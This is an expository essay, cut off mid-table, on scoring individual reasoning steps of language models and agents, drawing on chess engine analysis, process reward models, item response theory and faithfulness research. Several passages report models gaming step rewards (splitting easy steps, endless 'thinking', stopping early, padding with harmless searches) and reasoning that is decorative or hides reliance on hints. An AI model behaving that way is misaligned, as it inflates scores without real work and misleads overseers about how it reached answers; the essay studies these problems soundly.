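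By the Elo formula, a player rated 2700 should score about 99.8% against one rated 1600. Yet the stronger player agrees with the engine only 13 percentage points more often. In many positions, agreement with the engine evidently reveals little about which player is stronger.

### Which positions separate the players

Suppose a position offers only two moves. The model gives these figures for a small and a large gap between them:

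| Scaled gap | Better move chosen at 2700 | Better move chosen at 1600 | Expected loss at 2700 | Expected loss at 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 63% | 60% | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| 1.0 | 93% | 82% | 0.067 | 0.178 |

From a level position, a scaled gap of 1.0 means a drop of about 1.7 pawns. Both players make more mistakes in the small-gap position than in the large-gap one, but their expected losses there differ by less than 0.002. In the large-gap position they differ by 0.11, almost 70 times as much. A test made up of small-gap positions would need a very large number of moves to show which player was better.

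The expected loss is the sum Σ pᵢδᵢ from Regan's measure of challenge, now applied to the player whose move we are scoring. Regan (2024), in *Time and Difficulty*, calls it the hazard of a position and uses it to define difficulty for a player of a given strength. The adjusted score follows directly:

adjusted loss = actual loss − expected loss

Lower scores are better on this scale. With a 1600-rated player as the reference, finding the better move scores −0.178 in the large-gap position and −0.020 in the small-gap one, while choosing the worse move scores +0.822 and +0.030. The scale therefore gives credit for good moves, whereas plain centipawn loss would give the better move zero in both positions.

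The adjusted loss is the advantage over the reference player with the sign reversed. AI researchers who score progress against a completer already make this adjustment, at least for what is hard for that completer. The adjustment allows a fair comparison between models only if the reference is the same for all of them, because a model measured against its own average scores about zero however good it is.

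### How much depends on the position

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) measured how much human errors depend on the position, the player's skill and the time available. It used positions with at most six pieces, for which tablebases give the exact result. A blunder was any move that turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. The data covered 24.6 million decisions by amateurs playing online and 880,000 by elite tournament players.

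Their main measure of difficulty is very simple. The blunder potential, B, is the share of legal moves that are blunders, or how often a player choosing at random would go wrong. If a player is k times as likely to choose any given safe move as any given blunder, then

blunder rate = B / (k − (k − 1)B)

The formula roughly fits the data, with k at about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the elite players. When half the available moves are blunders, it gives error rates of 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the elite players. When nine in ten are blunders, the rates are 38% and 8%.

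Among the amateurs, raising the blunder potential by 0.2 affected the error rate more than a difference of 600 rating points did. Players rated 2700 blundered more often in positions with a potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. Time also affected the error rate less than the position did. In three-minute games, the blunder rate rose sharply in the last few seconds but varied little when players had more than about ten seconds left.

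Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict individual blunders in a sample where half the decisions were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They predicted 75% correctly from features of the position, 55% from the players' ratings and 53% from the remaining time. Adding ratings and time to the position's features didn't improve the result.

Skill still matters. An 1800-rated player almost always beats a 1200-rated one, because small differences per move build up over a game. Ratings also became more informative when the researchers held the position fixed. Across 25 frequent positions, the rating alone predicted 62% of decisions correctly. But if we compare two models on a few dozen steps each, and the steps weren't equally hard, the difference in scores may mostly reflect the difficulty of the steps.

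In some positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. The player had a forced win and could at worst draw, so these blunders were not deliberate gambles. A mistake in such a position is slight evidence of strength, but an adjustment that assumes better players always lose less would treat it as evidence of weakness.

People may not be good at judging difficulty by eye either. Anderson and colleagues showed chess players pairs of positions and asked them in which one White had blundered. The 720 participants were right 69% of the time, while the prediction model, which relied almost entirely on the blunder potential, was right 79%. Thinking time is a useful clue to how hard a player found the decision. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even in the same position, presumably because they were unsure what to do.

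### Difficulty that the values don't show

Blunder potential and expected loss depend only on how good the moves turn out to be, so they don't measure how hard it is for a player to see that a move is good. In *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), Regan describes a measure by his graduate student Tamal Biswas of how much a move's value rises as the engine searches deeper. Players at the 2700 level found the best move 70% of the time when its value had risen little, but 30% of the time when most of its value appeared only at greater depth.

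In a trap, a bad move looks good until the search goes deep enough. In the 2008 world championship match, Vladimir Kramnik made a capture against Viswanathan Anand that Stockfish 6 also rated highly at search depths of 9 to 14. One step deeper, the engine found Anand's winning reply, which Kramnik had missed. Scoring by final values alone treats this capture like any other blunder of the same size. Across more than a million moves, the mistakes of higher-rated players took steadily deeper searches to expose, so the kind of mistake a player makes is informative as well as its size.

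The Regan-Haworth model also has trouble with moves that are obvious to a person. It uses only the moves' values, so it treats an automatic recapture the same as a hidden winning move with the same lead over the alternatives. This may partly explain why, on the 1883 games, the power version predicted 69 errors of four pawns or more when there were only 35.

Regan later tested directly whether his ratings correct for difficulty. He explains the aim using his university exams, where an A requires 90% overall. A fifth of the questions are at the hardest level, and a student who gets 60% on those is still on track for an A. The raw 60% is therefore misleading, and a grade properly adjusted for difficulty would be an A on both the easy and the hard questions.

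His test used games from a 2024 team championship for senior players, mainly those rated 2000 to 2200. From their moves, the model gave them a rating of 2125, with a margin of 40 points. Sorting the positions by which side was ahead made little difference, with ratings between 2020 and 2170. Sorting by hazard did make a difference:

| Positions | Rating from the moves | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2125 | ±40 |
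| Hazard at most half of normal | 1800 | ±180 |
| Hazard at least 1.5 times normal | 2255 | ±65 |
| Hazard at least twice normal | 2170 | ±115 |

Players look better on easy positions before any adjustment, but after it these players looked more than 400 points worse on easy positions than on fairly hard ones, so the model seems to overcorrect. The pattern is less clear because the rating for the most hazardous positions is consistent with the overall figure. Still, Regan had been refining the model for more than a decade with a very large amount of data, which makes the result sobering. He gives an example of a position that was difficult to play in practice but whose hazard was low only because the crisis was still far off.

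Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, used a chess engine instead of a model of human choices. They defined a position's complexity as the time Stockfish 8 needs to search it to a depth of 21. To estimate what a comparable player would have lost, they had a weakened version of the engine, with a strength of about 2700, choose a move in every position. A full-strength version then graded both that move and the human's. They analysed more than 100,000 moves by players rated at least 2500.

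In complex positions, the players thought for longer and their results differed from the weak engine's more often, but were not systematically worse. The weak engine also makes more mistakes when a position is hard for it, and the study subtracts those mistakes. So complexity hurt the players and a comparable engine to a similar extent.

This design is easier to apply to AI than a formula for how humans choose. A researcher can give another model of similar strength the same unfinished solution and see how well it continues, without guessing which steps it is likely to take.

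### Easy steps and unfinished tasks

Most steps in a reasoning chain are routine, so a model can raise its average score by writing more of them. If a solution has five steps and one is wrong, 80% of its steps are correct. If the model splits the easy arithmetic into smaller steps, it might write 20 steps with the same single mistake, and 95% would be correct.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found that models learn to do this. One of the rewards they tried in reinforcement learning was

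reward = 0.4 × (share of correct steps) + 0.6 × (verdict on the whole solution)

The verdict is 1 or 0. In the example above, splitting the steps raises the reward by 0.06 without improving the reasoning. Models trained with step averages began splitting simple operations into many sub-steps.

An adjusted score largely removes this incentive, because a step that any reference model would get right has an expected loss near zero and so gets almost no credit. Scores for progress also give such steps almost no credit. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) uses progress scores, but most steps don't change accuracy and score zero, which left too little signal for training. The method therefore includes accuracy changes a few steps later, giving the current step a discounted share of them. This helps training, but it also gives some credit to routine steps that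 come just before an important one.

Subtracting an average doesn't help if the average doesn't account for the situation. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes training in which the scorer gave steps of general "thinking" higher rewards than steps that tried to solve the problem. When the training method added up the rewards, the model learned to keep thinking and never solve anything. The researchers also tried subtracting the average step reward of other answers to the same problem. This penalised answers with more steps, so the model learned to put everything into one very long step.

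An agent can also score well by stopping before the hard steps. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that weaker agents that stopped early had inflated shares of correct steps. Suppose a task has seven easy steps, on which a reference agent errs 2% of the time, and three hard ones, on which it errs 70% of the time. One agent does three easy steps correctly and gives up, so it scores 100%. Another completes all ten steps and gets two of the hard ones wrong, so it scores 80%.

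| | Stops early | Completes the task |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct steps | 100% | 80% |
| Errors made | 0 | 2 |
| Errors expected from the reference agent | 0.06 | 2.24 |
| Errors made minus errors expected | −0.06 | −0.24 |

The adjustment puts the agents in the right order, but the agent that gave up still scores slightly better than the reference. Scoring the decision to stop, like any other decision, fixes this. If the agent had a 30% chance of completing the task when it stopped, stopping counts as a loss of 30 percentage points.

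*SAT* (2026), a method for shortening reasoning, defines "step difficulty" differently, as one minus the step's score from a process reward model. A step is therefore difficult if the solution is unlikely to succeed after it. That makes sense for deciding where a model should think harder, which is the method's purpose, but it would work badly for adjusting scores. If a model miscalculates 7 × 8 and its chance of success falls from 0.95 to 0.10, the multiplication gets a difficulty of 0.90. Adjusting for that difficulty would reduce the penalty for the mistakes that a step score should expose. Difficulty has to be measured from the situation before the step, for example by how often other attempts go wrong at the same point.

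### Item response theory

Test designers have long had a method for comparing people who answered different questions. Item response theory estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies its simplest version, the Rasch model, to AI agents on coding tasks:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the agent's ability and b is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the agent succeeds half the time. Suppose one agent solves 88% of a set of tasks with a difficulty of −2, and another solves 50% of a set with a difficulty of +2. Their abilities are 0 and 2, so the second agent is much stronger despite its lower success rate, and we would expect it to solve 98% of the easier tasks.

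The difficulties measure more than the skill a task needs. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) fits the same model to agents' results and notes that the difficulty figure may also reflect factors such as the task's feasibility, how strictly it is graded and how familiar it is. A task that no agent can complete because its automatic test is broken would look very hard.

More elaborate versions use information from inside the attempt. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) gives each coding task four parameters: its difficulty, how sharply it separates strong agents from weak ones, the success rate from guessing, and the maximum success rate. It then uses a summary of what an agent did to adjust the difficulty and sharpness for that agent on that task. It still scores the task as a whole and doesn't estimate how hard any single step was.

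Xu and Ji (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model*, do work with single decisions. Their model assumes that people choose better actions more often, and that one skill parameter determines how strongly they prefer them. It then calculates how much each decision should raise or lower the estimate of a person's skill. Before a correction for how much other evidence there is, the effect is

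evidence from a step = skill × (expected gap − actual gap)

A gap is the difference in value between the best action and another. The expected gap is what someone of that skill would lose on average, so the bracket is the adjusted loss with its sign reversed. This gives the subtraction a firmer basis, because if people choose as the model assumes, actual minus expected loss is exactly the evidence a decision gives about skill, up to a constant factor. But Xu and Ji use the ordinary choice formula that failed on Regan's chess data. With Regan's power formula, the evidence would no longer be a simple difference.

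Xu and Ji also use "difficulty" in almost the opposite sense to Regan. They call a decision hard when the options have similar values, because even a skilled person will often miss the best one. Regan calls a decision hard when a player can expect to lose a lot of value. The small-gap chess position is therefore the harder of the two by Xu and Ji's definition and the easier by Regan's. Both definitions are reasonable, but a score "adjusted for difficulty" could use either.

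Xu and Ji tested the model on 200 simulated students playing peg solitaire. On the board with the most possible positions, the typical error in estimated skill (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.099, compared with 0.403 for an older method. The simulated students chose their moves by the same kind of rule that the model assumes, so this result supports the estimation method but doesn't show that real people choose this way. In records from an educational science game, players with higher estimated skill also completed more tasks and were more efficient.

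Neither test involved a language model, and none of these four works estimates the difficulty of individual steps in a model's reasoning. One obstacle is that item response theory needs many test-takers to answer the same question, while the steps differ from one reasoning chain to the next. Chess has the same problem outside simple endgames, since the positions that recur mostly come from opening theory that players have memorised.

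AI researchers can get around it, because they can stop a chain at any point and give the same unfinished solution to as many models as they like. But this takes a lot of compute. If ten models each propose a next step at all 154 points of an average AIME chain, and eight continuations estimate the value of each proposal, one chain requires 12,320 continuations. Doing this for only a sample of steps, and training a model to predict the difficulty of the rest, would take less compute.

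## How steps depend on earlier steps and whether they drive the answer

A chess engine grades each move against the best move available in the current position, so a blunder doesn't affect the next move's grade. The position on the board contains everything that matters for the next move except a few facts about the past, such as whether the king has already moved. A player who has just lost a rook can still find the best move in the worse position, and that move has a loss of zero.

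A reasoning step builds on earlier claims. If the third line of a solution wrongly states that x = 5, the fourth will probably use it. A judge then has to decide whether the fourth line is a second mistake or a valid deduction from a false premise.

Chess moves aren't fully separate either. Several can belong to one plan, and a single oversight can last several moves. Suppose White leaves a knight where Black can take it, Black fails to notice, and White leaves it there again. The engine records two losses of about 300 centipawns each for one oversight. Each number still has a clear meaning, because it measures what White gave up on that move. In a reasoning chain, by contrast, it is unclear what counts as a correct step after an error.

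### Stopping at the first error

Researchers usually avoid the problem by looking only for the first error, as ProcessBench does. They either discard the later steps or count them all as wrong.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* calls the correctness of later steps "ill-defined". The difficulty comes from its definition, under which a step is wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding text. These two tests normally agree in a sound solution, but they can conflict after an error. A deduction from an incorrect x = 5 may follow logically and still be false, while a correction may be true but contradict the line before it. The paper avoids this conflict by labelling the whole solution so far, but its main analysis assumes that models never correct themselves.

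That assumption suited older models, which wrote short solutions and rarely recovered from a mistake. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested three process reward models on solutions with right answers, some without any wrong step and others with an error corrected in a later step. The best reward model accepted 98% of the error-free solutions as correct and 88% of the self-corrected ones. For the other two, acceptance fell from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%.

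### One chain under three rules

Yang and colleagues show an 11-step chain in which the model has to find which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. Briana ran 4 units of distance in 2.5 units of time, so her speed was 1.6, second to Evelyn's 3.6. The model instead divided time by distance and got 0.625, which put Carla second with about 1.22. It found the mistake four steps later.

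| Step | Content | First-error rule | Valid given the premises | Yang and colleagues' rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Restates the data and plans to divide distance by time | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Gives Briana's speed as 0.625 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 6 | Works out the other speeds and ranks Carla second | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| 7 | Questions its reading of the data, then ranks Carla second again | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
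| 8 | Rechecks the speeds, but divides 2.5 by 4 for Briana | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 9 | Finds the mistake and ranks Briana second | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| 10–11 | Confirms the ranking and answers "Briana" | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| Share of correct steps | | 36% | 82% | 64% |

OpenAI's o1 assigned the labels in the last column using two rules. Under error propagation, a step that builds on an earlier error is wrong too. Under error cessation, a step after an error is correct if it repairs the error or starts a new, sound approach.

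The best rule depends on what the labels are for. The first-error rule identifies step 5, which is enough for someone looking for the source of the trouble. Judging each step given its premises shows that the model miscalculated in both steps 5 and 8, but it also marks a repeated wrong ranking as fully correct. Yang and colleagues' rules are the most useful for a program that has to decide whether to let the model continue, because the label turns positive again once the chain has recovered from its mistake. Labels based on continuations might count step 5 as correct, because a continuation can fix the mistake.

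A step that only expresses doubt is hard to label under any of the rules. If step 7 had contained only "maybe I made a mistake", it would neither repair the error nor build on it. Following its instructions, o1 would mark the step wrong because it offers no correction, although a justified doubt is arguably the start of a correction.

### Whether the extra labels help

Yang and colleagues used a language model to label 1.7 million samples by these rules, then trained a 7-billion-parameter scorer. Human checkers accepted 96.3% of o1's labels, 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 66.8% of GPT-4o's.

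The new scorer was the best at choosing among 64 answers to each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, with 81.6% accuracy against 77.8% for the next best scorer. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it tied for first place with 26.7%. It also had the highest F1 for labelling single steps, 82.8 against at most 76.8 for the others. But this comparison favours it, because the test labels appear to follow the same rules as its training data, while the other scorers had learned different conventions.

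In a more informative control experiment, the researchers trained another scorer on the same solutions but cut each one off at its first error. It chose the right answer to 78.0% of the MATH problems, compared with 79.2% for the scorer trained on the whole solutions. With enough additional solutions to match the other scorer's number of step labels, it also reached 79.2%. On AIME, the scorer trained on whole solutions still led by 23.3% to 16.7%, a difference of only two problems. Labelling past the first error therefore seems to help mainly by providing more labels per solution. There is little evidence that the later labels are worth more than the earlier ones.

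Dependencies between steps may matter more in longer chains. The scorer's lead over the average of its competitors grew from 0.4 percentage points on grade-school problems to 8.0 points on AIME. Solutions had about 7 steps on the grade-school problems and about 26 on AIME, and the AIME solutions also contained nearly five times as many words like "reconsider".

### Exploration and repair by agents

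A model can correct a mistake in its algebra, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent to the wrong customer. Fan and colleagues had this difference in mind when they built AgentProcessBench, which tests how well judges score agents' steps. The benchmark contains 1,000 attempts by five models at 200 tasks, including web research and customer service. People labelled all 8,509 steps as correct and effective (+1), neutral (0) or harmful (−1).

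The neutral label is mainly for exploration. An agent often can't know which web page contains a fact until it has opened several, so a fruitless search isn't necessarily a mistake. If the agent requests a valid address and the site returns an error, the step gets a 0. If it keeps repeating the request without changing anything, the label becomes −1. Chess analysis doesn't need such a label because both players can see the whole board.

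An agent earns +1 for finding an earlier mistake and acting to correct it. Until it does so or moves on to an unrelated part of the task, every step that depends on the mistake gets −1. A repair can earn +1 even if some damage remains, just as the best available move in chess gets full marks after the loss of a rook.

Under their instructions, judges must use only what the agent could have known at the time, which protects sensible decisions that turned out badly. They may also count a false statement as neutral if no later step relies on it, but they can only know that by reading ahead. The two instructions conflict, and neutral steps were the hardest to label.

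Fan and colleagues tested the propagation rule by having judges choose among eight attempts at each web-research task, with and without the rule. Removing it lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 50.9% with one reasoning model as judge and from 58.5% to 52.8% with another, but raised it from 49.1% to 52.8% with a non-reasoning judge. All these scores are multiples of 1/53, so the test probably had 53 questions, which would make the changes seven, three and two questions. Fan and colleagues suggest that only a strong judge can trace the consequences of an error, which is plausible but needs a larger test.

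#### Why judges are too generous and weak agents look good

Of the 20 models that Fan and colleagues tested as judges, the best matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps. It located the first error, or recognised that there was none, in 65.8% of attempts. Two human annotators working independently agreed on 89.1% of steps.

The strongest proprietary judge and the strongest open one both labelled too many steps as useful (+1), including many that were neutral. Fan and colleagues suggest that neutral steps are hard to recognise because a step's usefulness often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent uses a retrieved document or ignores it. If developers used these labels as rewards, an agent could raise its score by adding harmless searches.

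The propagation rule also counts one mistake many times, which favours agents that give up early. Suppose two agents make the same error in step 4. One stops there and scores 75%, with 3 of its 4 steps correct. The other builds on the error for eight more steps and scores 25%, with 3 of 12 correct. This adds to the advantage weak agents already gain by stopping before the hard steps. Comparing only the first errors avoids the multiple counting but gives agents no credit for repairing their mistakes.

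### Whether the written step is the decision

A chess move changes the position whatever the player was thinking. Similarly, an agent's refund or email takes effect whatever reasoning came before it. But a sentence of reasoning affects the answer only if the model uses it when producing the rest of the text. The model might have reached an answer before writing the sentence, or it might work from the question again without using the sentence.

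Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) separates two questions that this word often covers, whether the text influences the answer and whether it describes the model's internal computation. Experiments that change the text can only address the first. A sentence could strongly influence the answer and still give a false account of why the model wrote it.

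### Plans and calculations

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the influence of single sentences in two ways and got opposite results. They used 20 solutions that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote for 10 difficult problems, with about 144 sentences per solution.

In the first method, they interrupted the model before and after each sentence and made it answer immediately, 100 times at each point. By this measure, sentences that performed calculations mattered most. In the second method, the model continued reasoning to the end. The researchers generated 100 continuations with the original sentence and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence in its place. They kept only the replacements with a different meaning, because a paraphrase would reveal nothing about the sentence's importance. The importance of a sentence is then

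importance = D(answers without the sentence ‖ answers with the sentence)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if the sentence leaves the distribution of final answers unchanged. Here, planning and backtracking sentences mattered most.

An example with invented figures shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model makes a plan and then does the calculation the plan requires.

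| Point in the chain | Right answers if the model must answer now | Right answers if it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the plan | 10% | 30% |
| After the plan | 10% | 90% |
| After the calculation | 90% | 90% |

The first method assigns all the credit to the calculation, since the model can't state the answer without it. The second assigns all the credit to the plan, since the calculation was almost certain to follow. Both columns contain values as defined for scoring steps, but one assumes a completer that has to answer at once, and the other assumes a completer that can keep thinking.

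Bogdan and colleagues also found that some of the model's attention heads, the parts that draw information from earlier text, concentrate on a few sentences. These were often plans and checks too. Sentences that received more attention tended to have more influence on later ones, but the correlation was only 0.22. The methods agree better on which types of sentence matter than on which individual sentences do.

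### Most steps change little

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) defined a step's importance as the change it makes to the model's chance of reaching its final answer. This is the same as progress, except that the target is the answer the model gave, even if it was wrong. They generated 50 continuations from each step and called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

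Only about 2% of the steps written by a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model were consequential, and the share was even lower when the model used its longer "thinking" mode. In one solution, the model wrote twice, in nearly the same words, that it might have made a mistake. Its chance of reaching its final answer didn't change the first time, but rose from about 52% to 94% the second time, when it found a sign error in the position of a point.

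Language models that read the solutions were poor at picking out the consequential steps. Du and colleagues then trained models specifically for this task. Among the 0.5% of steps that these models rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential if the solution had a wrong answer, but only 8% to 16% if the answer was right. Part of the difference may arise because the solving model sometimes makes up a wrong answer in its last line, which is easy to spot. A process reward model that reads only the text probably also struggles to recognise which steps mattered.

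The other 98% of steps may still have been useful. A chain of 154 steps could raise the chance of success by 77 percentage points, half a point per step, without any step counting as consequential. A step can also be necessary without changing the chance of success. When a model evaluates a long logical expression, it may have to work out each part correctly, but if it always does so, its chance of success stays close to 100% throughout.

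With thinking mode on, the share of solutions in which the model was likely to succeed from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues infer that the model has effectively solved more problems before it starts writing. The same point limits this inference. Their estimate lets the model reason to the end each time, so a high starting value may only mean that its reasoning is reliable. Someone with a calculator is almost certain to get a long multiplication right, but doesn't know the answer before pressing the first key.

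### First answers and second thoughts

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep reasoning. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied this behaviour in 3,427 solutions from each of eight models. They defined reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next. In the runner chain, step 6 gives the first candidate, Carla. Steps 7 and 8 confirm it, and step 9 replaces it with the correct answer.

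That last kind of reflection is rare. More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong, and corrections from wrong to right usually accounted for less than 2%. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Checking can still be worthwhile even if most checks change nothing. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time and a check repairs a fifth of the wrong answers, accuracy rises to 84%, although the check makes no difference in 96% of the solutions. A score based on each check's effect would give nearly all of them a zero.

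Reflections can also help in training. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on solutions with different numbers of reflections, keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on solutions that continued to the sixth candidate answer were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on solutions that ended at the first, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Replacing reflections that only confirmed an earlier answer with ones that corrected a wrong answer made no clear difference. A step can therefore be useful for training even if it had no effect on the answer in its own chain.

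### The weight of the first step

If later reflection seldom changes the answer, the beginning of the chain should matter a lot. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on competition problems in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*. They counted everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, which could be a long passage, and asked the model to answer from that step alone. When this early answer was wrong, the accuracy of the final answer was 40% lower on average. The correlation between early and final accuracy was 0.60.

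Some of that correlation comes from the problems themselves, since a hard problem makes both answers more likely to be wrong. A drop remained when the researchers grouped the problems by difficulty, but the grouping was coarse, so they also manipulated the first step directly. They took the summary of a correct solution, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and gave the rest to the model as its first step. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model then got 94.8% of the problems right, but only 28.5% when the researchers changed the result in the text by 1 or 10. For Qwen3-8B, the same change reduced accuracy from 71.4% to 37.0%.

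These drops probably exaggerate the importance of an ordinary first step, because the inserted text was a nearly complete solution with a wrong result at the end. The loss across eight models was at most 11.4% on a benchmark that the same researchers built from faulty first steps. Still, the models in the first experiment clearly used the text inserted into their reasoning.

### Errors that the model ignores

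On easy problems, models often reach the right answer despite an error in an earlier step. Jia and Mu took solutions with correct answers, inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The error led Gemma-2-9B to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on questions of knowledge, and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. A Llama model showed the same trend. In a DeepSeek model trained for reasoning, errors spread less and the trend was weaker.

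Jia and Mu conclude that difficulty determines whether written reasoning influences the answer, but the kind of error also seems to matter more than they allow. When they changed numbers in multistep arithmetic problems from the hardest set, the model followed the error 64.5% of the time. On the same type of problem, it followed verbal errors, such as a false claim that some answer is clearly right, at most about 24% of the time.

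Ignoring an error isn't proof that the reasoning is only for show, either. A student reading a worked solution may notice a misprint, silently use the right number and continue. Jia and Mu's judges couldn't reliably separate silent recovery from open correction. Silent recoveries made up anywhere from 4.0% to 89.2% of the cases with no lasting error, depending on the judge's instructions. Only the share of errors that the model followed was stable. All three models are also small and old by current standards.

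Redundancy is another reason changing one step may have no effect. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that removing single steps, or intervening on them in other ways, revealed little because a model could recover the answer from the remaining steps. If two steps state the same result, deleting either one changes nothing, but deleting both may break the solution.

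Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, designed a score that partly allows for this. They slightly change the numbers in a step and measure how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes when it has to answer immediately. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with altered numbers in those steps too. The score is the average size of the two effects:

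True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose changing a step lowers the model's confidence from 0.98 to 0.97 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.60 to 0.20 when they are not. The step is nearly redundant but contains enough information to matter, and its score is 0.205, the average of the two drops.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005. On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of steps were decorative for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B, so decorative steps aren't limited to small models. Some of these steps looked like real verification. Because the model has to answer immediately, the score may undervalue plans, as Bogdan and colleagues' first method does.

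The best evidence for the score is that the researchers could remove the lowest-scoring half of the steps with little loss of accuracy, while accuracy fell quickly when they removed high-scoring steps. Since they removed many steps at once, simple redundancy between pairs of steps can't explain the result. They also trained a model on the shortened chains. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its average solution shrank by a third, from 732 tokens to 488, although the researchers report the reduction as 66%.

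### Evidence from inside the model

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the final answer in the activations of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. A probe, a small program trained to interpret them, could often predict the final answer long before a monitor reading the text could. The gap was largest on easy questions that mainly tested recall. On those questions, stopping the model once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On difficult science questions the reduction was at most 30%, which suggests that the model needed much more of its reasoning.

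They also found that backtracking and "aha" moments occurred almost only in responses where the probe showed a large change in the model's expected answer. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that some checks are decorative, because a response can contain both a real change in the expected answer and several decorative checks.

Hints in the question can also make the reasoning irrelevant to the answer. Du and colleagues gave a small Qwen model 100 moral questions, first alone and then with a remark about what an expert thought. Adding the remark reduced the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%, and the model agreed with the supposed expert 95% of the time. In earlier tests cited by Jia and Mu, reasoning models that relied on such hints mentioned them less than 20% of the time.

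The evidence is fairly strong that models rely more on their written reasoning when a problem is hard for them, but it doesn't show that every line records how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness also can't stand in for correctness. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that less faithful answers tended to be more uncertain, but found no consistent link between faithfulness and whether the answer was right.

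### Scoring a step that has no effect

A step can leave the chance of success unchanged for quite different reasons, and a score for correctness means something different in each case.

| Why the step changes nothing | Example | What a correctness score still tells us |
|---|---|---|
| The model would almost certainly have written it anyway | Routine arithmetic | Whether a necessary part of the solution is sound |
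| Other steps contain the same information | A repeated result | Whether the text is accurate, though the answer may not depend on this copy |
| The model had already settled on the answer | Reasoning written after following a hint | Whether the explanation is sound, but not why the model chose the answer |
| The model ignores the step | An inserted error that it silently skips | Whether the text contains a mistake, but not whether the answer is wrong |

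Routine arithmetic is like an automatic recapture in chess. The recapture earns almost no credit once the score is adjusted for difficulty, but a player who skips it ends up a piece down. Similarly, a developer who deletes every step with zero progress could remove steps the solution needs.

For a published proof or a worked example for students, correctness is what matters, because people will rely on the text. In reinforcement learning, a sentence's effect on the answer matters too. If developers penalise false sentences that the model doesn't use, it may learn to write better explanations without getting better at solving problems. If they reward only sentences that change the outcome, they give no credit for most successful checks.

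Directly measuring a step's effect on the answer takes many continuations, but researchers could do it for a sample of steps and find out how often the ones their scorer rated low influenced the answer. Du and colleagues' results suggest that having another model read the chain can't provide this information.

It helps to score an agent's reasoning and actions separately. If an agent writes that the rules forbid a refund and then issues one, the money is gone whether or not that sentence influenced the decision. AgentProcessBench already separates the two to some extent, since its instructions don't penalise an agent for using a tool without writing any reasoning first.

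## Combining step scores into one verdict

To find the best of eight reasoning chains with 154 step scores each, a developer must first combine each chain's scores into one number. The formula for doing this is called the aggregation rule. Chess websites use one to turn the scores of forty moves into an accuracy score for the game. Changing the rule can reverse a ranking even if every step score stays the same.

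### Six rules and three chains

Suppose a chain has n steps with scores s₁ to sₙ, each between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | Good steps make up for bad ones |
| Harmonic mean | n / (1/s₁ + … + 1/sₙ) | Good steps make up for bad ones only in part |
| Product | s₁ × … × sₙ | Every step must be right, and each score is the probability that its step is right if the earlier ones are |
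| Geometric mean | (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n) | Low scores count heavily, but length alone shouldn't lower the result |
| Minimum | the lowest score | The worst step decides |
| Last score | sₙ | The final score already takes account of everything before it |

In an invented example, chain A has 5 steps that score 0.90 each, and chain B has 20 steps that score 0.95 each. Chain C has 10 steps. One scores 0.30, and the other nine, including the last, score 0.99 each.

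| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 | B, C, A |
| Harmonic mean | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 | B, A, C |
| Geometric mean | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.88 | B, A, C |
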